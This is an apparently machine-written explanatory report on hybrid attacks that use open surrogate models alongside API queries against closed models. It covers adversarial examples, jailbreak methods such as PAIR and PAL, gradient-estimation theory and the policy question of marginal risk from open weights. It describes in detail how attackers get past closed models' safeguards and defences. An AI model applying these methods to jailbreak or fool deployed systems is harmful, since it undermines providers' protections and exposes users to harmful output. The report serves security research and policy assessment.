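# Hybrid Attacks on Closed Models: Combining Open Surrogate Models with API Queries

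## What hybrid attacks are and what would show a benefit from open weights

A hybrid attack is a method for making a machine-learning model misbehave when the attacker cannot see inside it. The model under attack, called the target, is closed. Its developer runs it on private servers, and outsiders can reach it only through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests and receive answers. The attacker also runs a second model, called the surrogate or proxy, locally as a stand-in for the target. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, they can compute how any small change to an input would alter the surrogate's output. The attacker uses the surrogate to find promising inputs, tries them on the target, and uses the target's answers to correct the search.

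Surrogates are easy to obtain because Meta, DeepSeek and other developers publish model weights for anyone to download, while Anthropic offers Claude only as a service. If hybrid attacks clearly beat attacks that only query the target, published weights help an attacker who already has API access; otherwise, they add little to this particular danger.

### Adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

Much of the research concerns image classifiers, models that take a picture and return a label. For example, a company's classifier might receive a photograph of a cat and return "cat" with a score of 0.90, "dog" with 0.07 and "fox" with 0.03. An adversarial example is the same photograph with a change that a person would hardly notice but that makes the classifier return a wrong label. If x is the photograph, c(x) its true label, f the classifier and δ the change, an untargeted attack needs f(x + δ) ≠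 c(x), so any wrong label will do. A targeted attack is much harder because it needs f(x + δ) = ŷ, where ŷ is a label the attacker picked beforehand, such as "fox". In both cases, the attacker must usually keep the size of δ below a fixed limit ε.

The counterpart for language models is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give a reply its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks differ from image attacks in two important ways. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but cannot change a word slightly, so a failing prompt cannot be turned into a working one through a smooth series of tiny changes. A wrong image label is also easy to spot, whereas a person or program has to read a language model's reply to judge whether it achieves the attacker's goal.

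### Transfer, query-only and hybrid attacks

An attacker with the target's weights can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels most quickly lowers the score for "cat", and change the image in that direction. Attackers can't do this when the target is closed, but they have found two basic alternatives.

In a transfer attack, the attacker downloads another classifier, uses its gradients to alter the cat photograph until that classifier labels it a fox, and then sends the result to the target. Each attempt uses one query. The method relies on the two models having similar boundaries between cats and foxes, which they often don't. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) tested targeted transfer on ImageNet, a standard large collection of labelled photographs. At most 0.2% of the examples transferred from any single local model, and 3.4% from a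 group of local models together. Transfer methods have improved a great deal since, so these figures are not a fixed limit.

A query-only attack uses no surrogate and relies only on the target's answers. The simplest version estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. The attacker raises the value slightly, then lowers it, and compares the two scores for "cat"; the difference gives the slope for that value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so one full step takes 6,144 queries. ZOO, the first attack of this kind, needed over two million queries on average for an ImageNet photograph. Some later methods change all the pixels at once in a random direction, which takes as few as two queries per step. Others skip the gradient and keep any random change that improves the score. Attackers still try to limit queries because each one takes time, usually costs money, and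 gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

A hybrid attack uses both a surrogate and repeated feedback from the target. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) uses "hybrid" in a different sense, for attacks that combine optimising strings of tokens (the units of text a language model reads) with rewording the request in ordinary language. Combining these methods does not in itself involve a surrogate.

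### What the target returns

How fast an attacker can learn from a query search depends on what the API returns. Suppose the attacker makes a small change to the cat photograph, and the target's score for "cat" falls from 0.90 to 0.88. If the API returns scores, the attacker sees the fall, keeps the change and builds on it. If it returns only the label, the attacker sees "cat" both before and after the change and learns almost nothing from the query.

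Label-only attacks on classifiers get around this by starting from a picture that the target already labels "fox" and moving it step by step towards the cat photograph, checking that the label stays "fox". This works, but slowly. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, reports that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeeded almost always within the same limit. Many commercial APIs fall between these two cases, returning scores for only the few most likely labels.

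However, more information helps only if the attack can use it. In one experiment, Suya, Suri and colleagues gave attackers the score of the top label and allowed 100,000 queries. A label-only attack that ignored the score mostly beat two attacks built to use it.

Language model APIs also vary in how much feedback they give. Some return probabilities for the tokens of a reply, which lets an attacker measure small improvements, much as with an image. Others return only the text. A program can grade these replies on a scale, but two flat refusals get the same grade, so the attacker can't tell which prompt came closer to working. The backwards trick has no obvious equivalent either, because an attacker who already had a working prompt for the goal wouldn't need to search.

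In principle, a surrogate is most valuable where the target's feedback is poorest, because it supplies the graded signal that the target doesn't. But poor feedback also makes it harder to notice when the surrogate is misdirecting the search. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### What a surrogate can do in a hybrid attack

A surrogate can play four roles, and an attack may combine several of them:

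- Warm start. The attacker alters the cat photograph until the surrogate returns "fox", then sends it to the target. If the target still returns "cat", but with a score of 0.60 and no longer 0.90, the query search begins from this half-successful picture and not from the original.
- Choice of search direction. At each step a query search has to pick a change to test. The attacker can pick it at random, or favour changes that the surrogate's gradient points to.
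- Proxy filtering. The attacker generates, say, 500 altered photographs, scores all of them on the surrogate at no cost in queries, and sends only the best five. This suits text well, where candidates are separate prompts, and an attack on language models called PAL relies on it. The surrogate's scores need not match the target's, so long as good candidates end up near the top of the ranking.
- Retraining on the target's answers. Every query yields a picture together with the target's response to it. The attacker trains the surrogate on these pairs so that it comes to resemble the target more closely, and then returns to one of the other uses.

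Suya, Suri and colleagues sort hybrid attacks on image classifiers into two main types. In the first, the surrogate improves the query search by providing a better starting point or a better set of changes to sample from. Warm starts and search directions belong to this type, and proxy filtering fits best here too. In the second, the attacker uses the target's answers to improve the surrogate, either by retraining it or, if there are several surrogates, by adjusting how much each one counts. The distinction matters for policy because an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers could in principle start from an untrained model, in which case open weights supply only a head start.

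Some of these roles have better evidence than others. In their 2019 paper, Suya and colleagues stated three of them as hypotheses and found only the warm start generally useful. They found no evidence that surrogates provide useful search directions, because the gradients of the local and target models were almost at right angles, so one gave almost no information about the other. Other groups still built attacks around surrogate gradients. Even a weakly related direction can sometimes save queries, and how many it saves is partly a mathematical question.

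### The with-and-without test

The cleanest way to measure what a surrogate contributes is to run one attack twice, once with the surrogate and once without, while holding everything else equal: the target, the list of goals, the feedback from the API and the query budget, meaning the largest number of requests allowed per goal. The surrogate benefit is the difference in attack success rate, the share of goals achieved within the budget:

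benefit at budget q = success rate with surrogate at q − success rate without it at q

Suppose a random search is allowed 500 queries for each of 100 cat photographs. If it gets the closed model to label 62 of them as foxes from a cold start, and 80 from a warm start supplied by the surrogate, the benefit is 18 percentage points. With 20,000 queries each, both versions might succeed on all 100, and the benefit in success rate would be zero even though the surrogate still saved many queries. A success rate measured at only one budget can therefore overstate or understate the benefit. Averaging the number of queries over successes only can also mislead, because an attack that fails on every hard photograph will seem to need few queries.

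The right control depends on the surrogate's role in the attack. For a warm start, the control begins from the original photograph. When the surrogate supplies search directions, the control draws them at random, and for proxy filtering, it sends a random five of the 500 candidates. Retraining needs two controls, one with no surrogate and one with the surrogate as downloaded, to show whether the gain came from the open weights or from the target's answers. Queries used to collect training data have to count against the budget.

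Papers often report instead that their new hybrid attack beats an older query-only attack. This is weaker evidence that the surrogate helps, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. If the new attack reaches 80% success and the old one 50%, the new search procedure might have reached 78% without the surrogate, which would then have added only two points. Suya and colleagues urge researchers to compare attacks that have the same access and information, and they overturned one published claim just by giving the older baseline the surrogates too.

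The with-and-without test shows only what a surrogate adds to one method, but attackers can choose among methods. If a surrogate raises a weak search's success rate from 30% to 60% while another query-only attack already reaches 95% on the same target with the same budget, a competent attacker gains nothing from the surrogate. Convincing evidence that open weights help must therefore include both a gain from adding the surrogate to the same attack and a result that the best available query-only attack does not match.

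### Three uses of open weights in an attack

Attacks on language models often use several models, any of which may be open. A surrogate imitates the target. An attacker model writes or rewrites candidate prompts but does not imitate the target. A judge decides from the target's reply whether the attack succeeded. In the attacks by Ahmed and colleagues, one component optimises token strings using the gradients of an open model, a separate language model writes prompts, and Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, judges the replies.

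Only the surrogate has to resemble the target to be useful. An attacker model must write well without refusing the task, and a judge must recognise harmful replies. A closed model behind another API could fill either role, although its provider might block such use. Open weights remove that obstacle. PAIR, a jailbreak method in which an attacker model revises its prompt after each reply from the target, is therefore a query-only attack even when the attacker model is open. Studies that compare PAIR-like methods with and without a stronger attacker model measure a real effect of open weights, but not the benefit of using a surrogate.

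Using a judge on the target's replies saves no queries, because each reply already required a query. If the attacker instead uses the same judge on a surrogate's replies to choose which prompts to send to the target, the judge is part of proxy filtering.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) bring a version of the with-and-without test to the policy debate on open weights. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. Their six steps for assessing it are to identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies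 of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also point out that the baseline can be a closed model behind an API, and that analysts should examine how well its safeguards work before assuming it is safer.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which reviewed the subject under a presidential order, adopted a stricter version. NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, it must be greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already in circulation. Under the third condition, experiments that show a large benefit from using today's open models as surrogates may still be weak evidence against releasing the next one, unless it would make a better surrogate. However, *International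 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, warns that small increases in risk that look acceptable release by release can accumulate into a large one.

The same assessment warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, and that such flaws are harder to find by running the closed models alone. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter makes a similar point, citing a jailbreak found on Meta's Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. But the evidence behind both statements shows only that attacks transfer. The assessment cites a single paper, by Zou and colleagues in 2023, in which prompts developed on open models were used unchanged on closed ones. Transfer shows that open weights can be sufficient for an attacker. It doesn't show whether the same attacker could have done as well with queries alone, and the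 claim that flaws are "harder to find" without weights depends on that comparison.

More recent policy work has not closed the gap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as still unclear. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) weighs openness against marginal risk throughout, but its four misuse risks concern what people do with the open model itself, such as removing its safeguards, and not its use against someone else's closed model. An attacker who can get the harmful output from a modified open model has no reason to attack a closed one, so surrogate benefit matters only when the closed model can do something that open models cannot.

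## Theory: when a surrogate can save queries

A query-only attack on an image classifier uses most of its queries to find out which way to change the image. A surrogate supplies a guess at that direction without querying the target. For one small step against a target that returns scores, the value of the guess follows from fairly simple geometry. Even a surrogate gradient almost at right angles to the target's can be as useful as several hundred queries per step.

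### Estimating a gradient with random probes

Let D be the number of pixel values in the picture x. Let f(x) be the target's loss, a number that the attacker computes from the scores and that rises as the target gets closer to a wrong label. The attacker wants the gradient of f, written g. They pick a random direction u of length 1, move the picture a tiny distance σ along it and query the target again. The change in the loss gives the slope along u:

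(f(x + σu) − f(x)) / σ ≈ u · g

After q such queries, called probes, the attacker estimates g by multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging the results.

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and g measures the estimate's accuracy. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The squared cosine is more useful because it equals the share of the gradient's squared length that the estimate captures, and the attack's guaranteed progress per step is proportional to it. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that a well-sized step along the estimate improves a smooth loss by at least cos² × ‖g‖² / (2L), where L limits how fast the gradient can change.

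To see how much random probes capture, imagine D directions chosen at random but all perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared cosines between g and these D directions add up to 1. Nothing favours any one of them, so each accounts for 1/D on average, and probing q of them gives

expected squared cosine = q / D

This figure is exact when the probes are perpendicular. If the attacker draws them independently, it is about q / (D + q − 1), which is almost the same when q is much smaller than D.

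A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has D = 150,528. With 50 probes, the expected squared cosine is 0.00033, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.018 and an angle of 89 degrees. The attack can still work because it takes many such steps. Using 100 probes doubles both the progress and the number of queries per step, so the total number of queries in the theoretical bound stays the same.

Combining the probes more cleverly would not help much either. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) proves that the standard method is close to the best possible when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Doing better requires prior information, but it need not be very accurate. When Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random, a single step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Signs guessed this way have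 a cosine of about 0.2 with the true signs.

### What "almost orthogonal" means for an image

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that the gradients of different ImageNet classifiers were almost orthogonal (at right angles). Suya and colleagues observed the same when they found no benefit from surrogate search directions. In two or three dimensions, you could indeed learn almost nothing about one such gradient from the other.

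In 150,528 dimensions, however, nearly every pair of directions is almost perpendicular. A random direction typically has a cosine of 1/√D, or 0.0026, with the target's gradient. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.05, the angle is still 87 degrees, but the squared cosine is 0.0025. That is 376 times the squared cosine for one random direction and 7.5 times that for 50 probes. A query-only attacker would need about 376 probes at every step to match it.

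So a report that the cosines are "close to 0" doesn't show whether a surrogate is useful, because that could mean 0.003, which is hardly better than chance, or 0.05, which is very valuable.

### Mixing the surrogate's gradient with random probes

In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) worked out how much an attacker should rely on the surrogate. They called their method prior-guided random gradient-free (P-RGF). In *Guided evolutionary strategies*, Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018) had independently developed a similar idea for general optimisation.

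Let v be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and let α be its cosine with the target's gradient. We can take α to be positive, because a single probe along v shows whether the loss rises or falls, and the attacker can reverse v if it falls. P-RGF tilts every probe towards v:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

Here r is a random direction at right angles to v, drawn anew for each probe, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Every probe is v when λ = 1 and has no component along v when λ = 0. Setting λ = 1/D gives ordinary random probing.

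The best λ is the one that minimises the expected squared distance between g and the estimate ĝ. Only the estimate's direction matters to the attack, so the calculation first rescales ĝ to fit g as well as possible. If g has length 1, the remaining error is

error = 1 − (g · E[ĝ])² / E‖ĝ‖²

where E stands for the average over random probes. Two quantities determine this error:

N = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²) / (D − 1)

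M = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²) / (D − 1)²

N is the average squared slope along a probe. It also equals g · E[ĝ], since each probe contributes its direction multiplied by its slope. M is the squared length of the average estimate. Averaging over q probes leaves M unchanged but divides the random scatter around it, N − M, by q. The share of the gradient captured is therefore

F(λ) = N² / (M + (N − M)/q)

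As a check, λ = 1 gives F = α², the squared cosine of the surrogate alone, and λ = 1/D gives the q / (D + q − 1) of random probing. Maximising F gives the optimal weight λ*:

- λ* = 0 if α² ≤ 1 / (D + 2q − 2)
- λ* = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1) / (D + 2q − 2)
- λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1) in between

For a 224 by 224 image and 50 probes, the two thresholds are cosines of 0.0026 and 0.0256. Below the first, the surrogate is no better than a random direction, and the attack does not use it. Above the second, the attack uses only the surrogate and skips the 50 probes. The surrogate with a cosine of 0.05 is well above the second threshold.

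The attacker doesn't know α but can estimate it with few queries. One probe gives the slope along v, and dividing that slope by the length of g gives α. About ten random probes are enough to estimate the length, because the average squared slope along a random direction is ‖g‖²/D. The length changes slowly, so Cheng, Dong and colleagues re-estimate it only every ten steps.

Between the thresholds, P-RGF gains surprisingly little, because each probe blends v with a random direction and the attacker can't tell which part produced the slope. Cheng, Wu and Zhu analyse a better arrangement. The attacker probes v once on its own, probes q random directions at right angles to it, and adds up the results. The captured shares then add too:

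expected squared cosine = α² + (q / (D − 1))(1 − α²)

This is never less than q/D, so even a useless surrogate adds only one query per step. The table compares the two methods for a 224 by 224 image and 50 random probes. Without a surrogate, these probes give a cosine of 0.018.

| Surrogate's cosine α | P-RGF weight λ* | Cosine of P-RGF estimate | Cosine with a separate probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
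| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.053 |

### Prior information that needs no surrogate

These comparisons overstate the surrogate's advantage because they assume that a query-only attacker knows nothing about the gradient, when such attackers know a good deal. Ilyas and colleagues found that the true gradients at successive steps of an attack typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so an estimate from one step is still useful at the next. They also found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. An attack that used both facts, but no surrogate, needed two to four times fewer queries than the best earlier method.

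Because of the second fact, an attacker can search a coarser image, for example one of 50 by 50 pixels, and enlarge the changes to full size, which reduces the search to 7,500 dimensions. If half of the gradient's squared length survives this coarsening, fifty probes give a cosine of 0.058 instead of 0.018, which is better than the surrogate's 0.05. The attacker can still gain by combining the two, but the surrogate is no longer worth hundreds of queries per step. How much the surrogate helps depends heavily on the query-only method it is combined with.

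A surrogate can also narrow the search. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-based Adversarial Black-box Methods is Easy*, argue that researchers overestimate how often surrogate gradients fail. Their attack first tries the surrogate's loss gradient. If that doesn't improve the loss, it tries random mixtures of the gradients of the surrogate's 1,000 class scores. For an image with 268,203 pixel values, this confines the search to at most 1,000 dimensions. A random probe in this smaller space beats one in the full space as long as the smaller space contains more than 0.4% of the squared length of the target's gradient. The surrogate can therefore help even when its loss gradient points in the wrong direction, if it responds to roughly the same image features as the target.

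### Proxy filtering as a counting problem

For text, the natural counterpart is proxy filtering. Suppose an attacker has 128 candidate prompts, 4 of which would improve the attack, and can send 32 to the target. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use these batch sizes by default. If the attacker picks 32 at random, the chance of missing all four improvers is

(96/128) × (95/127) × (94/126) × (93/125) = 0.31

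so the chance of including at least one is 0.69. Now suppose the attacker sends the 32 that score best on the proxy, and each improver has an independent one-half chance of being among them. The chance of including at least one rises to 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 0.94. An attacker without a proxy would have to send about 64 candidates to do as well, so a rather mediocre proxy halves the number of queries.

If the proxy ranks prompts worse than chance, filtering with it takes more queries than random selection. Random selection keeps each improver with probability 0.25. A proxy that keeps each with probability 0.1 lowers the chance of including at least one to 0.34. If every round offered a similar batch, the attacker would need about 93 queries for each successful round, compared with 46 for random selection. The proxy could rank this badly if the target's developer had trained the target to resist prompts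 known to work on open models, since the proxy would rank those prompts highest.

A bad proxy is also harder to detect than a bad gradient. With one probe, the attacker can discover that a surrogate gradient points the wrong way, then reverse it and use it. A filter based on a bad proxy discards the improvers before they are sent to the target, so when a batch fails, the attacker can't tell whether the filter removed the improvers or the batch contained none. Sending a few randomly chosen candidates as a check would help, but it uses extra queries.

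The assumption of independence also matters. Candidates in a batch are often small variations on one prompt, so a proxy that wrongly drops one improver will probably drop the others. In the extreme case, it keeps all four improvers or drops all four with equal probability. Each improver still has a 0.5 chance of surviving, but the chance that at least one survives is also only 0.5, which is worse than random selection. A proxy's average accuracy alone therefore doesn't predict whether filtering will save queries.

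### Local steps, labels and text

The gradient results describe one small step from one picture. A successful attack must change the label while keeping the total change to the picture small, and the best local direction may not lead there. Cheng, Wu and Zhu prove their convergence bounds for a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, and leave the general case to future work. A neural network's loss is not convex. The target's scores must also be precise enough to show the effect of a tiny change. Rounding or noise can hide that effect, and larger probes make the slope estimate less accurate.

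If the target returns only a label, f(x) is unavailable, but the attacker can instead measure how far the picture must move in a chosen direction before the label changes. They then look for directions in which that distance is shorter. Measuring the distance by repeated halving takes several queries, but a single query can show whether it is shorter or longer in a slightly different direction, though not by how much. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* that using these single-query comparisons reduces the expected squared cosine to about 2/π, or 64%, of q/D.

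They also show that a surrogate can make such an attack worse. Their simpler method tests the surrogate's direction with one better-or-worse query and gives it the same weight as each random direction. For a 32 by 32 colour image and 200 probes, this helps only if the surrogate's cosine is between about 0.014 and 0.61. The upper limit arises because equal weighting gives a very good surrogate far too little weight. Even a perfect surrogate would yield an estimate with a cosine of only 0.07, whereas random directions alone reach 0.20. A second method spends extra queries measuring the slope along the surrogate's direction and uses the result to set its weight. In theory, this improves the estimate whenever α² exceeds about 2/(πD), which corresponds to a cosine of only 0.002 for a 224 by 224 image.

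The theory fits text less closely. An attacker can't change a prompt by a tiny amount, so q/D has no direct equivalent. The filtering calculation still applies because it needs only a ranking, but it counts a round as successful whenever the batch contains an improver, even if the attacker can't recognise it. With text-only feedback, the 32 replies may all be refusals, and the attacker then can't tell which prompt, if any, was an improver.

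### Surrogate benefit and the query budget

A surrogate helps less as the attacker sends more probes, because it provides a fixed amount of information about each step while the probes together provide more. With 50 random probes per step, adding a separate probe along the surrogate with a cosine of 0.05 multiplies the expected squared cosine by 8.5. The factor falls to 1.75 at 500 probes and 1.07 at 5,000. P-RGF also gives the surrogate less weight as the number of probes grows. Going from 50 to 500 probes raises the cosine threshold for relying on the surrogate alone from 0.0256 to 0.081, so the attack no longer skips its probes for this surrogate.

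An attacker with a larger total budget could keep to 50 probes per step and take more steps, which preserves the 8.5-fold advantage for as long as the surrogate's cosine stays at 0.05. The difference in success rates still eventually disappears, because the query-only attack also succeeds when given enough queries. Suppose the number of queries a query-only attack needs is spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 across photographs, and a surrogate halves the number for each photograph. With a budget of 500 queries, the success rates are 5% without the surrogate and 10% with it. At 5,000 they are 50% and 100%, and at 10,000 both are 100%. The surrogate benefit rises from 5 percentage points to 50 and then falls to zero, even though the surrogate always saves the same proportion of queries. The benefit is greatest at intermediate budgets, where the hybrid attack mostly succeeds and the query-only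 attack often fails.

Filtering has a similar limit. If the attacker in the earlier example can send only 8 of the 128 candidates, a random selection includes an improver with probability 0.23, so a good proxy could help considerably. If the attacker can send 96, that probability is already 0.997, and a proxy can add very little.

The surrogate's guesses may also get worse during an attack, as Cheng, Dong and colleagues observed when they tracked its cosine from step to step. Using a surrogate can then make the attack worse than using none. Ma and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, using only its labels. They measured the average size of the change needed to alter the label, so smaller is better. After 1,000 queries, their second method with one surrogate of a different design, ResNet-50, had reached 42.8, against 51.1 for the corresponding attack without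 a surrogate. After 10,000 queries it was behind, at 5.2 against 4.6. The queries used to measure the slope along the surrogate's direction may be part of the reason, since the theory compares the accuracy of estimates and not the total number of queries they need. With a second surrogate closer in design to the target, the attack was ahead at both query counts, with 26.5 and 3.6.

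## Experiments on image classifiers

Image classifiers provide the most direct evidence on hybrid attacks because researchers can run the same search on hundreds of images, with and without a surrogate, and count the queries. When the target returns scores, a surrogate usually saves queries, often most of them. When the target returns only labels, surrogates help a lot at small query budgets, but in targeted attacks the best query-only methods can match or overtake hybrid ones.

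### Warm starts

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya and colleagues tested warm starts on three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet. They altered each image until it fooled a group of surrogates, then sent it to the target. If the altered image didn't fool the target, they started a query search from it, under the same limit on the total change. As a control, they ran the same search from the original image.

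Suya and colleagues did this with two search methods, AutoZOOM and NES, which estimate the target's gradient from its scores. They made the task hard by aiming for the least likely label. The table gives their results for ordinary targets, first without the surrogates and then with them. The number of queries per success includes those spent on failed attacks.

| Images | Search | Direct transfers | Success rate | Queries per success | Queries per success where transfer failed |
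|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 91.3% → 98.9% | 1,610 → 282 | 3,248 → 770 |
| MNIST | NES | 62.8% | 77.5% → 89.2% | 3,284 → 1,000 | 8,254 → 3,376 |
| CIFAR10 | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 92.9% → 98.2% | 1,203 → 276 | 2,143 → 781 |
| CIFAR10 | NES | 63.6% | 98.8% → 99.8% | 1,091 → 340 | 1,632 → 934 |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 95.4% → 98.0% | 44,354 → 30,089 | 45,166 → 31,174 |
| ImageNet | NES | 3.4% | 100% → 100% | 18,797 → 14,430 | 19,030 → 14,939 |

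On CIFAR10 with AutoZOOM, the surrogates cut the cost from 1,203 queries to 276. Part of this saving has nothing to do with the search, because 63.6% of the altered images fooled the target at once. Suya and colleagues also give the cost for the images that failed to transfer, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the saving came from direct transfers and how much from warm starts. Out of 1,000 images, 636 take one query each. If the other 364 took 2,143 queries each, as they did from a cold start, the average would be about 780. Warm starts bring those 364 down to 781 queries each, and the overall average down to about 285. So direct transfers and warm starts each account for roughly half of the saving. (The estimate treats every search as a success, which is why it differs slightly from the reported 276.)

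On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the altered images transferred to the target, so nearly all of the reduction in queries came from better starting points. The reduction was also smaller, at 23% for NES and 32% for AutoZOOM. An altered image that fails to fool the target therefore still saves some queries, but far fewer than one that succeeds.

On CIFAR10, Suya and colleagues found that three small, simple surrogates worked almost as well as deeper ones against a much larger target. Using several surrogates instead of one mattered more, saving on average 45% of the queries on CIFAR10 and 53% on MNIST.

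The effect on success rates was modest. It was largest for NES on MNIST, at about 12 percentage points. There was no effect for NES on ImageNet because the query-only attack already succeeded every time.

The low ImageNet transfer rate is also out of date. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues ran newer transfer attacks on DenseNet-201, an ImageNet classifier. One attack succeeded on fewer than 20% of targeted attempts after the usual 40 steps on the surrogates, but on nearly 80% when it ran much longer. The extra steps take computing time but no queries. The conditions were somewhat easier than in 2019, since the attacker could make slightly larger changes to each image and one of the four surrogates, DenseNet-121, came from the same family as the target. Even so, a hybrid attacker today would probably get many more one-query successes on ImageNet than the table suggests.

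### Adversarially trained targets

Warm starts barely helped when the target had gone through adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels so that it learns to resist them. For these targets, Suya and colleagues switched to untargeted attacks. On CIFAR10, ordinary surrogates cut the number of queries by only 3.8% with AutoZOOM and 0.7% with NES. For 269 of the 1,000 images, AutoZOOM did worse starting from the surrogates' adversarial example than from the original image.

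Suya and colleagues then tried two adversarially trained surrogates. Against an adversarially trained target, the direct transfer rate rose from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the savings rose to 20.5% with AutoZOOM and 32.1% with NES. Against an ordinary target, however, the direct transfer rate was 18.4%, compared with 63.6% for ordinary surrogates. They suspect that ordinary classifiers rely partly on faint patterns that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore. If so, attacks on the two kinds of model have to change different features of the image.

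When all five surrogates were combined, 63.5% of attacks transferred to the ordinary target but only 9.5% to the adversarially trained one, perhaps because the attack concentrated on the surrogates that were easier to fool. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained could try each group of surrogates on a few images and keep the one whose attacks transfer more often. Ma and colleagues also matched adversarially trained surrogates to adversarially trained targets in their label-only attacks, and got their best results with two such surrogates. Adversarially training a target therefore makes ordinary open models much less useful to an attacker, but this protection weakens once similarly trained open models are available.

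Ordinary surrogates were still useful for deciding which images to attack. Some attackers need only a few successes and don't care which images produce them. Suya and colleagues ranked 1,000 CIFAR10 images by how many surrogates an attack on each image could fool and how few steps it took. Against the adversarially trained target, trying images in this order took about 20 queries to produce ten successes, compared with 101 in random order.

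For images that failed to transfer, the target's own scores gave a better ranking than the surrogate's. Finding ten more successes with AutoZOOM took 1,248 queries with the target ranking, 3,465 with the surrogate ranking and 26,336 in random order. A query-only attacker could also rank images by the target's scores, using one query per image, so most of this gain doesn't depend on open weights.

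### Surrogate gradients

Suya and colleagues had less success using surrogate gradients as search directions. On MNIST and CIFAR10, the surrogates' gradients were almost at right angles to the target's, so they concluded that simply mixing the two wouldn't work, but left open whether a more sophisticated method might. Retraining the surrogates on the target's answers helped only on MNIST.

P-RGF is such a method, since it estimates how good the surrogate's gradient is at each stage and weights it accordingly. Cheng, Dong and colleagues tested it in untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the target model's scores, one surrogate (ResNet-152) and at most 10,000 queries per photograph. They also ran the attack without the surrogate, and repeated both versions with coarse probes, which change blocks of neighbouring pixels together. The table gives the average number of queries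 per successful attack.

| Target | Full-size probes, no surrogate | Full-size probes, surrogate | Coarse probes, no surrogate | Coarse probes, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

All of these versions succeeded on at least 97.7% of the photographs, so leaving out the failures hardly affects the comparison. The surrogate reduced the number of queries by 43% to 61% with full-size probes, but by only 29% to 46% with coarse ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that a surrogate helps less when the attacker already searches efficiently. On VGG-16, coarse probes alone did almost as well as the surrogate alone.

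The weight strongly affected the number of queries. When Cheng, Dong and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 and used coarse probes, the attack on VGG-16 took 634 queries, compared with 372 without a surrogate. The surrogate also increased the number of queries on the other two targets. So Suya and colleagues had good reason to doubt a simple mixture, even though the gradients contain useful information.

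Surrogate gradients also raised success rates sharply against some defences that process an image before classifying it. With full-size probes, the success rate rose from 19.5% to 60.4% against a defence that alters each image at random and from 41.5% to 61.4% against JPEG compression, but only from 50.3% to 51.4% against a filter that removes noise. Surrogate gradients probably helped against the random defence because random alterations obscure the small score differences that probes measure, whereas the surrogate's gradient doesn't depend on the target's answers. With coarse probes, the gains were between 6 and 27 points.

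Lord and colleagues relied on surrogates much more heavily. Their attack, GFCS, takes large steps along the surrogate's loss gradient and uses the random mixtures of class-score gradients only as a fallback. They ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 photographs per target, again with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. The median number of queries was 6 on VGG-16, 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception-v3, with success rates of at least 98.6%. When they ran P-RGF with its default settings, the medians were 128, 62 and 282. These medians aren't comparable with the averages for P-RGF, which a few very hard photographs can raise considerably.

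The attack was unreliable without the random mixtures, succeeding on 59% of photographs for VGG-16, 76% for ResNet-50 and 38% for Inception-v3. Adding surrogates made the mixtures less necessary. With four surrogates, the attack succeeded on 80% of photographs for Inception-v3 using loss gradients alone.

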